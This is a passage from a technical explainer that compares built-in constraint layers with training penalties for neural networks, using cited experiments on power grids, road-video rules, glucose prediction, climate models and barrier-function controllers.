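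| Routing flow through 8 nodes: cost above the optimum | 152% | 151% | 10% |
| Running a 118-node power grid: cost above the optimum | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The investment task is the best case for the soft-radial layer. No fund could make up more than 25% of the portfolio, and the score was the Sharpe ratio after trading costs. Across the five training runs, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.06 for both the soft-radial layer and RAYEN. On two other groups of assets, the soft-radial layer's lead over RAYEN shrank to 0.02 and 0.01.

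The shape of the feasible set and the position of the optimum seem to matter at least as much as whether the layer preserves every direction of the gradient. RAYEN loses the gradient along each line from the inner point, yet it matched the soft-radial layer on the last three tasks. Projection to the nearest point also loses gradients, but it did far better on the flow problem. In a further test, Schneider and Kuhn placed every optimum on the boundary, and the soft-radial layer missed 6.4% of the possible improvement while RAYEN missed 5.3%.

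### How much time does enforcement take?

A layer with a direct formula adds a fixed, usually small amount of computation. For linear limits, the soft-radial layer only has to find which limit the line from the anchor meets first. In the investment task, its predictions took 0.76 milliseconds and its training took 15 seconds, compared with 5.8 milliseconds and 46 seconds for projection to the nearest point.

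The gap was much wider on the 118-node grid. Training took just over two hours with nearest-point projection, compared with 4 seconds with the soft-radial layer, and predictions took 2.8 seconds instead of less than a millisecond. But for this grid Schneider and Kuhn used Dykstra's algorithm, an older method that projects onto the constraints in turn. Other algorithms find the nearest point much faster.

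One of these is Πnet, the iterative layer that Grontas and colleagues built on the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. They trained networks to solve a family of non-convex optimisation problems in two sizes. The small problems had 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 limits, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. They compared Πnet with DC3, with a conventional solver called IPOPT, and with JAXopt, a software library whose general-purpose solver took the place of Πnet's projection. These are the median times in seconds for one problem and for a batch of 1,024:

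| Method | Small, one | Small, batch | Large, one | Large, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 0.033 | 42 | 10.2 | 10,720 |
| JAXopt layer | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.058 | 19.4 |
| DC3 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| Πnet | 0.0056 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.28 |

On a batch of large problems, Πnet took about a quarter of a second and IPOPT took almost three hours. DC3 was even faster, but its answers to the large problems broke the constraints too badly to be useful. Grontas and colleagues accepted an answer if no constraint was off by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of problems.

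These differences are larger in training. On the large problems, 12 training passes with the JAXopt layer took about 14 hours. In a separate comparison on the small problems, 25 passes took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers, another general-purpose tool, and 4 seconds with Πnet on a graphics processor.

Some of Πnet's speed comes from rescaling the equations before training so that none has much larger coefficients than the others. On the large problems, the layer needed 50 rounds per prediction with rescaling and automatic tuning, compared with 350 with tuning alone.

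There is less reason to use a network when the problem is small and convex. OSQP, a conventional solver that can reuse work between similar problems, solved one such problem in 0.6 milliseconds, while Πnet took 5.5. The network's speed on large batches would not help an insulin pump that makes one decision every five minutes.

Memory can also become the limit before running time does. *Only Project Once* (2026) tested existing methods for enforcing constraints on engineering problems, some with very many constraints. In one case, 39 of 40 runs ran out of memory while assembling the matrix of constraint derivatives.

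### Can engineers add the limit after training?

The simplest way to avoid these training difficulties is to train an ordinary network and add the layer only when making predictions. The layer still enforces the limits just as strictly, but the predictions are often worse because the network wasn't trained to account for how the layer changes its outputs.

Suppose that changing the first generator is ten times as costly as changing the second, so that the loss is

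$$10\,(y_1 - 40)^2 + (y_2 - 50)^2,$$

and the total may not exceed 60. For simplicity, ignore the minimums. A network trained without the limit learns to predict (40, 50). Projecting this to the nearest feasible point gives (25, 35), as before, with a loss of 2,475. The best feasible answer is about (37.3, 22.7), with a loss of 818. A network trained with the layer can learn this answer, because its loss already includes the effect of the projection.

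Grontas and colleagues point out that the unconstrained problem may have no solution. If the loss keeps falling as an output grows, and only the constraint limits that output, training without the constraint pushes the output towards infinity.

They also compared two networks on their small non-convex problems. One trained with the layer in place throughout, while the other trained with a penalty for violations and had the layer added afterwards. After about 8 seconds of training, the first network's answers were on average 0.2% worse than the solver's, and the second's were 2.2% worse. Training for 50 seconds reduced the first network's gap to 0.07%, but more training did not improve the second's.

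Engineers can still start from an existing network if they continue training after attaching the layer. Schneider and Kuhn tested this on 1,024 quadratic problems:

| Training | Soft-radial: gap to the optimum | RAYEN: gap to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| With the layer throughout (50 passes) | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Without the layer, attached afterwards | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Without the layer (20 passes), then with it (30 passes) | 2.9% | 3.6% |

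The soft-radial layer did worse than RAYEN when attached afterwards because it also moves already feasible outputs. In the earlier example, it would change an ordinary network's correct prediction of 8 to 7.88 or 6.97. Thirty more training passes were enough for the network to adjust.

Training with the projection layer is not always practical. *Only Project Once* reports this problem with ENFORCE, a method that corrects outputs step by step to satisfy nonlinear constraints. ENFORCE has an optional gate that rejects any projection step during training that does not lower a penalised loss. In the engineering tests, training was unstable without the gate, but with it the network effectively trained as if there were no projection.

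## What happened when both approaches were tried on the same task?

A constraint built into the network's structure guarantees zero violations, so its violation count is known before the experiment starts. Comparing it with a penalty is still useful, because the experiment measures how much violation remains under the penalty and how much the built-in constraint reduces accuracy, if at all.

### Squeezing a network between limits

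Engineers often have an older model that they trust but find too crude to use alone. For a car, it might be the *unicycle model*, a few equations that link position, heading and speed. Sridhar and colleagues fit a network to recorded data while keeping its predictions close to a model of this kind. They only need to run the trusted model, so it can be a black box. Their method has four steps:

1. They take the inputs from the recorded data and add others that have no recorded outcome, concentrating on situations where the rule matters, such as a parked car.
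2. An algorithm called a *neural gas* picks several hundred to a few thousand representative inputs. Each one defines a cell, which contains the inputs nearest to it.
3. They sample points in each cell, run the trusted model on them and note the lowest and highest value of each output.
4. The network ends in a scaled sigmoid, which keeps each output between those two values for the cell that contains the current input.

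For example, if the trusted model's glucose predictions at the sampled points of a cell range from 118 to 122 mg/dL, the network's prediction stays in that range for every input in the cell. The guarantee holds even if the samples miss the trusted model's true extremes. The trusted model is continuous, so it produces every value between 118 and 122 somewhere in the cell. If its output changes by at most 2 mg/dL per unit of distance between inputs, and the cell is 3 units across, no value in that range is more than 6 mg/dL from the trusted model's prediction anywhere in the cell.

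The limits can make predictions less accurate, and Sridhar and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. If the raw network is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the limited network is never off by more than

$$2\varepsilon + \alpha w,$$

where $w$ is the width of the widest cell and $\alpha$ is the raw network's Lipschitz constant. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 2$ and $w = 3$, the bound is 8. Halving the width of the cells reduces it to 5.

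The bound assumes that the real system also stays close to the trusted model. If the trusted model is 50 mg/dL too high everywhere, its limits push even a perfect network about 50 mg/dL too high, however small the cells are. Smaller cells leave the network less room to correct the trusted model, and with enough of them the network copies the trusted model, including its errors.

The training loss also keeps an augmented Lagrangian term that penalises distance from the trusted model, so the method combines a built-in constraint with constrained training. Because the main baseline uses the same loss without the limits, any difference between the two networks should come from the limits.

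### A parked car, a patient and six drones

Sridhar and colleagues ran three tests, all on simulated data. In the first, a network learned how a car moves from 15,000 examples recorded in the CARLA driving simulator. The limits came from the unicycle model, and the extra inputs all represented cars at rest. Compared with the untreated network and the augmented Lagrangian, the limits reduced the average violation by about four orders of magnitude and the maximum by about three. The prediction error was similar or slightly higher. Training took fewer than 300 gradient steps with the limits and 12,000 with the augmented Lagrangian.

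They then repeated the test that a network had failed in 2019. Each network started from a parked car with no throttle and predicted the next 20 time steps, using its own output as the next input. The untreated network and the one trained with the augmented Lagrangian both predicted that the car would drift. The limited networks predicted little or no movement.

The drone test used recordings of six simulated drones flying in circles, and the simulation included drag and the downwash from other drones. The trusted model was a standard set of equations for a four-rotor drone. The limits reduced violations by up to six orders of magnitude, with a large improvement between 1,000 and 2,000 cells.

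In both tests, "violation" means distance from the trusted model beyond the permitted amount. The glucose test also measured violations of a rule that people care about directly. The network received ten past values each of glucose, insulin and meals for a simulated patient and predicted glucose 25 minutes ahead. The trusted model was linear, with negative coefficients for insulin, so it obeyed the insulin rule exactly. Sridhar and colleagues then raised the insulin in each test input by a random amount between 0.6 and 1.0 and checked whether the prediction rose:

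| Network | Maximum violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Limits, 1,000 cells | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Limits, 1,500 cells | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Limits, 2,000 cells | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The augmented Lagrangian made almost no difference, while 2,000 cells cut the maximum violation by about 95%.

The violation doesn't reach zero because the limits enforce closeness to the trusted model and not the insulin rule itself. In a cell with limits of 118 and 122, the network may predict 118 for one dose and 122 for a larger one. Both predictions are within the limits, but together they break the rule by 4. More generally, let $M$ be the trusted model, $f$ the network and $\delta$ the largest distance between them. If $x'$ is the input $x$ with more insulin, then $M(x') \le M(x)$, so

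$$f(x') - f(x) \;\le\; \big(M(x') + \delta\big) - \big(M(x) - \delta\big) \;\le\; 2\delta.$$

Smaller cells reduce both $\delta$ and the largest possible violation. That violation reaches zero only when the network matches the linear model exactly, in which case there is no reason to train a network. The sign-restricted network that Kushner and colleagues tested in 2020 satisfies the same rule exactly without using cells.

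The penalty in this test was also applied to the wrong quantity. Like the limits, it acted on the distance from the trusted model. A penalty on the derivative with respect to insulin, like the one in the recent glucose forecaster, might have done much better than 3.81, but Sridhar and colleagues didn't try one.

### HardNet against a penalty

Min and Azizan compared their closed-form enforcement layer with an ordinary network, a squared penalty and DC3, which corrects its output step by step. All four used networks of the same size.

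The simplest task was to fit a curve between −2 and 2. Four stretches of the curve each had an upper or a lower limit. The networks trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, so 40% of the range had no data. Min and Azizan later repeated the task with data from the whole range, and then with a different curve, limits on both sides and only ten training points. Each cell in the table gives the mean squared error, followed by the maximum violation in brackets:

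| Training data | No constraint | Penalty | DC3 | HardNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range only | 1.85 (3.16) | 2.36 (3.70) | 1.15 (2.31) | 0.16 (0) |
| Whole range | 0.04 (0.73) | 0.05 (0.69) | 0.04 (0.48) | 0.06 (0) |
| Ten points, limits on both sides | 0.14 (0.92) | 0.15 (0.99) | 0.20 (1.27) | 0.15 (0) |

In the first row, the network did worse with the penalty than without it. The penalty acted only at the 50 training inputs, and its changes to the weights happened to make the curve worse outside the training range. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the maximum violation was 0.25 with the penalty and 0.29 without it, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

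Much of HardNet's apparently large gain in accuracy in the first row comes from the limits themselves. At 2, the correct value is −2 and the upper limit is −1.5. At −2, the correct value and the lower limit are both 5. A network that extrapolates badly therefore still ends up close to the right answer once its output is moved to the limit. This helps when engineers know such informative limits, but looser limits would have helped much less.

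Min and Azizan could also have applied the penalty at unlabelled inputs between −2 and 2. The second row is closer to that comparison because its training data cover the whole range. There, the network trained with the penalty was about as accurate as HardNet, but its maximum violation was 0.69, barely below the ordinary network's 0.73.

The next task was to solve non-convex optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 limits. A conventional solver reached an average objective of −14.28, where lower is better:

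| Method | Objective | Largest violation of an equation | Time for the test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| No constraint | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 78 s |
| Penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms | 1,344 s |

The unconstrained network's objective is meaningless because its answers are far outside the feasible set. HardNet's objective was within about 1.3% of the solver's, while the penalised network's was 8% worse than the solver's and its answers satisfied none of the 50 equations. However, the penalised network trained 17 times faster than HardNet. HardNet trained without its constraint layer for the first 100 passes through the data.

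### Steering around obstacles

In HardNet's third test, the built-in constraint had a clear drawback. A simulated vehicle had to steer past two elliptical obstacles while keeping a running cost low. The running cost grew mainly with the vehicle's distance from its target.

Min and Azizan expressed safety through a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive while the vehicle is in a safe state. The controller has to satisfy

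$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

at every moment, with a fixed positive $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $h$ is 2, then $h$ may fall by at most 2 per second. When $h$ has dropped to 0.1, it may fall by at most 0.1 per second, so the vehicle has to slow its approach as the margin shrinks. The condition is linear in the two accelerations that the network controls, so HardNet's layer can enforce it for both obstacles.

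| Controller | Cost | Maximum violation | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 421.9 | 157.6 | 118.9 |
| Penalty | 480.1 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| DC3 | 480.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| HardNet | 518.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional safety filter | 948.3 | 0 | 0 |

HardNet's cost was 8% higher than the penalty method's. Whether that increase is worthwhile depends on how serious the penalty method's violations are. The barrier condition requires more than avoiding a collision, and in the example that Min and Azizan plot, the penalised vehicle also appears to avoid both obstacles. Its violations may mean only that it approached too fast. Still, the condition exists to leave room for safe manoeuvres later, and an engineer who relies on it in a safety argument can't use a controller that violates it.

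The fairer comparison for HardNet is probably with a conventional safety filter, which offers the same guarantee. The filter takes a controller designed without obstacles and changes each command as little as safety allows. It cannot plan ahead to reduce the total cost, and HardNet's cost was 45% lower than the filter's.

### 243 rules for road videos

The 243 road-scene rules mentioned earlier come from Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*. They wrote the rules for 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. In these videos, every box around a road user or traffic light has labels from a list of 41. Most of the rules forbid two labels from applying to the same box. For example, a traffic light can't be both red and green. Other rules require a label, such as one for some kind of road user or traffic light in every box.

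They kept only rules that all the human labels obeyed. This excluded "pedestrians cross at crossings", which people break, and "nothing moves both towards and away from the car", which some mistaken labels broke. The remaining rules allow only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels.

Six standard detectors broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. The share was lowest when a detector assigned every label with a confidence above 0.1, and rose to 99% when the threshold was 0.9. Many of these violations are probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, because it includes neither a road user nor a location, and the detectors' predictions also broke about two rules on average. However, all six detectors sometimes labelled a light as both red and green. More accurate detectors did not consistently break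 fewer rules.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried three remedies on each detector. The first was a penalty, in three versions based on fuzzy logic, with weights of 1, 10 and 100. The second was to correct the detector's labels after training. A solver found the permitted set of labels with the fewest changes, which took a few thousandths of a second at most. This always lowered accuracy slightly, because every change counted equally, however reliable the label. If a detector labels a light both red and green, for example, dropping either label is one change. They therefore gave more weight to changes to labels that the detector usually gets right, and the correction then never lowered accuracy. The third remedy combined the penalty with the correction.

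The table shows the results for the detector that did best overall. The scores are mean average precision, with a predicted box counting as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least 50% or 75%:

| Version | Score, 50% overlap | Score, 75% overlap | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.78 | 15.98 | In at least 92% of predictions |
| Penalty | 31.78 | 17.26 | No significant reduction |
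| Correction | 30.78 | 16.03 | None |
| Penalty and correction | 31.81 | 17.27 | None |

The penalty for breaking rules produced nearly all the gain in accuracy, while the correction guaranteed that predictions followed the rules. Somewhat surprisingly, the penalty improved the detector without noticeably reducing how often it broke the rules. The penalty may have shifted many confidences in the right direction, which improves the ranking of predictions, but rarely moved them across the threshold that decides whether a label applies.

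But the same version of the penalty lowered both scores for one of the other detectors. The table in *ROAD-R* lists the best result from several weights and thresholds, so differences of a few hundredths of a point aren't meaningful.

In their follow-up, Stoian and colleagues found that the penalty also lets a detector learn from unlabelled video, which correcting a finished detector's output can't do. With 10% of the labels, ordinary training scored 24.49. When they trained first without the penalty, then added an equal amount of unlabelled video and applied the penalty to all of it, the best version scored 27.24.

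### Power grids and bond portfolios

Constante Flores and colleagues tested their blend of a task network and a safe network on two kinds of planning problem. One was to find the cheapest generation plan for a power grid as demand varied, and the other was to divide money among bonds. They compared it with DC3, with the linear safe rule on its own and with Gurobi, a commercial solver. "Gap" is the average amount by which the objective missed the optimum, and DC3's violation is relative to the size of the limits:

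| Task | Blend: gap | DC3: gap | DC3: violation | Safe rule alone: gap | Time per problem, blend | Time per problem, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond portfolio | 2.4% | 29.6% | 0.053 | 48.6% | 2.8 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 57-node grid | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.026 | 8.9% | 2.2 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 118-node grid | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.999 | 21.5% | 2.3 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 200-node grid | 1.0% | 18.9% | 0.210 | 11.5% | 2.5 ms | 5.5 ms |

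Neither the blend nor the safe rule alone had any violations on any task. But the safe rule's plans were far too costly on their own, so the task network clearly helped reduce the cost.

These results are limited evidence about penalties, because Constante Flores and colleagues didn't test a network with only a penalty. DC3's loss included a penalty, but they chose its weight from only two or three values, which were 0, 500 and 5,000 on the 118-node grid. They also used the same step size for DC3's corrections on every task, although DC3 is sensitive to that setting. A violation of 0.999 means that the excess was roughly as large as the limits themselves, which seems to reflect poor tuning more than what DC3 can do.

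Gurobi, a conventional solver, was faster than the blend on the portfolio problem and the three smaller grids, and took only about twice as long on the largest grid. All of these problems are linear, which suits such solvers.

The blend's performance also depended on how it was trained. On a 30-node grid, a network trained from scratch ended with a gap of 10.6%, almost the same as the 10.2% of the safe rule alone, probably because the layer was discarding most of the task network's output. When Constante Flores and colleagues first trained the task network to copy the safe network and then to lower the cost, the gap fell to zero.

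### Conserving energy in a climate model

Climate models can't simulate individual clouds across the whole planet, so researchers train networks to estimate what the clouds do. Such a network may create or destroy a little energy at every step. Over decades of simulated time, the errors can exceed the effect of the greenhouse gases the model is used to study.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues compared both approaches on this problem in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019). Their network took 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicted more than 200 others, including heating and moistening at 30 heights. The outputs had to satisfy four equations for the conservation of energy, water and two kinds of radiation. They trained it on 42 million examples from a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean.

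The penalised networks minimised

$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE},$$

where $P$ is the mean squared violation, MSE the mean squared error and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. Beucler and colleagues varied $\alpha$ over this whole range. As it rose, the violations steadily shrank and the errors steadily grew. No setting gave the best of both.

The built-in version predicted all but four of the outputs and calculated those four from the equations. It satisfied the conservation laws to within about a billionth of a percent, and its error was no more than 3% higher than that of the most accurate unconstrained network. Beucler and colleagues attribute the extra error partly to harder training and partly to the four calculated outputs, which accumulate the errors in the predicted outputs. When they calculated the heating at a different height, the extra error moved to that height. Giving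 the calculated outputs more weight in the loss removed this pattern.

Adding true information didn't improve the predictions because an equation constrains only a combination of the errors. Suppose two outputs must add up to 10 and the correct values are 6 and 4. Predictions of 7 and 5 break the equation by 2 and have a total squared error of 2. Predictions of 9 and 1 satisfy the equation exactly, but their squared error is 18. With over 200 outputs and four equations, most errors are free to cancel. Beucler and colleagues found that the constraints did improve predictions of the total heating that appears in the energy equation. The built-in version predicted this total best, followed by the penalised one. Predictions of rainfall and of heating at individual heights didn't improve in the same way.

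### How fair are these comparisons?

Most of these researchers were testing their own built-in methods, so they had more reason to tune those than to tune the penalty. Min and Azizan report one penalised network for each task, with the same weight for equations and limits. In the optimisation test, that network satisfied every limit but none of the equations, which suggests that two separate weights would have worked better.

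Two recent papers on physical systems tuned the penalty more thoroughly. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026), which builds non-linear equations into a network by approximating them with linear pieces, tried 30 settings of the penalty weights and kept the one with the smallest violations. The penalised network's violations were still orders of magnitude larger than those of the network with the equations built in. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) varied the penalty weight on a model of a distillation process and found it hard to choose one that gave both a good fit and small violations. In one version of the task, its network with built-in constraints had an average violation of about $10^{-7}$ and fitted the data better than an unconstrained network.

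Better tuning would therefore probably narrow the gap in violations but not close it, as the earlier arithmetic for squared penalties suggests. The gaps in accuracy are less certain, because a different penalty weight could widen or narrow them.

A search over penalty weights can also stop too early. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) tested networks on arithmetic with remainders, with an internal vector constrained to a length of 1. The penalty version didn't reach 95% accuracy on unseen sums at any of eight weights from 0.001 to 100, while the built-in version reached it in all ten runs. But the penalty version's highest accuracy, 43%, came at the largest weight, so a larger one might have done better. The two versions also differed in other parts of the network, so the paper doesn't treat the test as a direct comparison of hard and soft constraints.

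The penalties often had less information as well, because they act only at the inputs sampled during training. Researchers can reduce this disadvantage by sampling more inputs, which HardNet's first curve-fitting test didn't do. Sridhar and colleagues sampled thousands of extra inputs, but their augmented Lagrangian still failed. More sampling isn't always enough, because violations can remain between the sampled points, as Wiedemann and colleagues also found.

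The tasks are also far from real use. The car, patient, drones, obstacles and climate were simulated, and the power-grid tasks used a simplified, linear version of the physics. Only the road videos were recorded in the real world, and for those the researchers enforced the rules after training rather than as part of the network.

In these studies, penalties compare better on accuracy than on constraint violations. A penalty tied with HardNet when the data covered the whole range, and it had a lower cost in the obstacle test. On the road videos, the penalty improved the best detector much more than correction did. A penalty also worked best in the 2017 pose study, although it was compared with constrained training, not a built-in constraint. Even *ENFORCE*, which proposes a built-in method, acknowledges that penalties have proved effective in practice and remain a dominant approach in scientific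 machine learning.

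## When can a prediction obey its constraint and still be dangerous?

Suppose a glucose predictor ends in a scaled sigmoid that keeps every output between 40 and 400 mg/dL, the range of the sensor. The true value is a dangerously low 55, and the network outputs 180. The prediction satisfies the constraint, but an algorithm that uses it may keep delivering insulin to someone who needs sugar.

The limits exclude some errors. If the true value is 55 mg/dL, the prediction can't be more than 345 mg/dL too high. But a prediction of 180, which is 125 too high, satisfies the constraint just as well as a prediction of 56.

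Predictions can also satisfy a rule that compares them with one another and still be wrong. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, trained models on records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the risk of developing diabetes within periods of one to ten years. This risk can't fall as the period gets longer, because anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six. Yet for over 99% of patients, the neural networks predicted a lower risk for some longer period than for a shorter one. A built-in rule would remove these contradictions, for example by raising a six-year risk of 3% to match a five-year risk of 4%. If the true six-year risk is 12%, the corrected prediction obeys the rule but is still far too low.

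### Limits that exclude the truth

Tighter limits leave less room for error, but they require more knowledge, which may be wrong. Suppose engineers add a rule that glucose changes by at most 30 mg/dL in half an hour. After a reading of 81, the prediction for half an hour later must lie between 51 and 111, so 180 is impossible. But one patient in the records that Kushner and colleagues used went from 81 to 43 in half an hour. A network with this rule could not have predicted 43, however well it was trained. Even the wider range of 40 to 400 comes from the sensor's limits, and a patient's glucose can fall to 30.

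Limits estimated from data have a similar weakness. Suppose engineers set them to the lowest and highest of $n$ independent recorded values. A new value from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values, so the chance that it is the new lowest or highest is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 99 recorded values, 2% of new values fall outside the limits. These are the extreme cases, which often matter most for safety.

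Limits can also come from theory, as in Brosowsky's car controller, whose guarantee depends on the assumptions behind its safety rule. The safe distance of 30 metres at 30 m/s assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 metres instead of 56.25, so the safe distance becomes 41.25 metres. In the rule's worst case, a rear car that kept a gap of 30 metres would hit the front car at about 45 km/h without having broken any limit.

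When recorded outcomes break a rule, either the rule or the records may be wrong. *ROAD-R* rejected two rules. The one about pedestrian crossings was false, but the one against moving both towards and away from the car was true, and the labels that broke it were wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that any real driving system would have to include the true rule. They find it odd to train a network on labels known to be wrong and then correct its outputs.

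### Safe steps, unsafe system

Even a correct limit on each output can fail to prevent harm that builds up over time. A pump limited to 1 unit of insulin every five minutes can deliver 12 units in an hour. Insulin acts for several hours, so these doses can add up to a dangerous total even though each is within the limit.

HardNet's obstacle test addresses this problem with control barrier functions. These turn "stay out of this region" into a limit on each action, $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, where $h$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At the edge, $h$ cannot decrease, so a system that starts in the safe region stays there.

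Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 7 m/s². If the obstacle is $d$ metres away and the car's speed is $v$, a suitable choice is $h = d - v^2/14$, the distance left over after full braking. An acceleration of $a$ changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{7}\,a.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 14 m/s, the condition becomes $a \le (h - 14)/2$:

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
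|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 16 | 1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 6 | −4 m/s² |
| 14 m | 0 | −7 m/s² (full braking) |
| 10 m | −4 | −9 m/s² (impossible) |

At 30 metres the car may still speed up slightly, and at 14 metres it must brake fully. If the obstacle first comes into view at 10 metres, no available action meets the condition. An enforcement layer that enforces both the braking limit and the obstacle condition would then have an empty feasible set.

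The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the car. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 19.6 metres to stop from 14 m/s. At 14 metres from the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision, although $h$ is zero and the state still counts as safe.

A wrong sensor reading has a similar effect. If the sensor reports 20 metres when the true distance is 14, the condition permits braking at 4 m/s², although the car needs 7 m/s². After half a second at the lower rate, the car can't stop in time. The controller has stayed within the limit it calculated, but it calculated that limit for the wrong position.

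van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, address both the missing action and the uncertain state. They start with a *backup controller* that engineers have already shown can keep the system inside a small safe region. At each moment, their method predicts where this controller would take the system from its estimated state. It surrounds the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true path, and restricts the action so that the envelope stays safe and ends in the small region. The method therefore always has a safe action available, because it can hand control to the backup. The proof still assumes exact knowledge of how the system moves and a known limit on the sensor noise. van Wijk and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

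### How much a wrong position matters

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) measures the effect of a wrong state estimate on a simulated drone flying past an obstacle. The drone made 1,000 flights with each filter. With the standard barrier condition, 0.1% of flights failed when the estimates were fairly accurate, and 17.7% failed when the permitted error was three times as large. Without a filter, 82% of flights failed at the larger error, so the standard condition still prevented most collisions.

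One remedy is to subtract a safety margin from the condition, but the margin may be too small. The best earlier method of this kind still failed in 3.8% of flights at the larger error. A stricter remedy is to require an action that is safe for every position the drone might be in. This prevented all failures on the drone, but it can leave a vehicle stuck in front of an obstacle when no single steering direction is safe for all of its possible positions.

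Rober and colleagues' method falls between the two. They assume the worst possible position for the part of the change in $h$ that doesn't depend on the chosen action, and use the estimated position for the part that does. A quick calculation afterwards can often, but not always, certify that the chosen action is safe. They then trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation and adjusted it on simulated journeys to make it less conservative where the safety margin allowed. Neither version had a collision in simulation. The network version took 0.57 milliseconds per step on the drone, compared with 0.47 for the standard condition and 45 for the strict method.

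They also tested the network on a four-legged robot that walked between two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they deliberately added a sideways error of 15 centimetres to its estimated position. It collided in 3 of 10 trials with the standard condition and in none of 10 with the learned correction. But ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the 10,000 clean tests.

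The learned correction has no formal guarantee for situations unlike those in training. It also needs a known bound on the estimation error. In the robot trials, Rober and colleagues set this bound to cover errors they had measured or introduced themselves. A robot in ordinary use would need to get the bound from another source.

### Can a network supply the missing error bound?

An *observer* is an algorithm that estimates a system's full state from its sensor readings. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) trains one with a bound on its error. The observer runs a learned model of the system and corrects the model's state whenever a reading arrives. Another network learns a measure of the distance between two estimates. If this distance always shrinks when both estimates are updated with the same readings, the effect of a wrong starting estimate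 gradually fades.

Bae and colleagues use HardNet's layer to enforce the shrinking, but the condition involves two estimates at once, while the observer has to correct one at a time. They therefore enforce it on a network that sees both estimates, then train the observer to imitate that network. The constraint is exact for the network with two estimates and only approximate for the observer itself. With perfect readings, the observer's error eventually falls to at most

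$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}},$$

where $\Delta$ combines the largest errors of the imitation and of the learned model, $\alpha$ is the rate of shrinking and $\varepsilon$ relates the learned distance to the ordinary one. With their settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a $\Delta$ of 0.2 gives a bound of 1. Reducing $\Delta$ a hundredfold, to 0.002, only reduces the bound to 0.1.

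To use this bound, engineers must know the largest difference between the learned model and the real system over the whole region of use. Test data can't establish that maximum without further assumptions. The observer worked well in three simulations, and it had a lower error than an earlier learned observer (4.0 against 5.3) with noisy readings from a chaotic system. However, Bae and colleagues did not test it with a safe controller, which is the combination that motivates the method.

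*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) uses an observer that estimates only the quantities in the barrier condition and derives a certified error bound for them, but the method covers only linear systems. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) handles a wider class of systems by combining neural-network observers with a barrier condition that allows for estimation error. The evidence for this second method is a proof and a simulation.

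### Small numbers that weaken a guarantee

HardNet's formula for a single limit divides by $\|a\|^2$, the squared size of the limit's coefficients. When the coefficients are very small, the correction becomes very large and training becomes unstable. Bae and colleagues avoid this by keeping the divisor at 0.0001 or above.

The minimum divisor can leave most of a violation in place when coefficients are small. Suppose a single output has a coefficient of 0.001 and the limited quantity is 0.5 too high. The exact formula divides by 0.000001 and lowers the output by 500, which removes the violation. With the minimum divisor, the layer lowers the output by only 5 and removes 1% of the violation. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only where the coefficients are large enough, so they rely partly on a soft constraint, a training penalty that discourages small coefficients.

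Rounding usually leaves much smaller violations. In single precision, neighbouring numbers around 300 are about 0.00003 apart, so a plan for three generators to supply exactly 300 megawatts in total may be off by roughly that much. The error is too small to matter to a grid operator, but a program that tests for exact equality could reject the plan, and a simulation that reuses its own output thousands of times could accumulate the error.

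### A plausible value from a broken network

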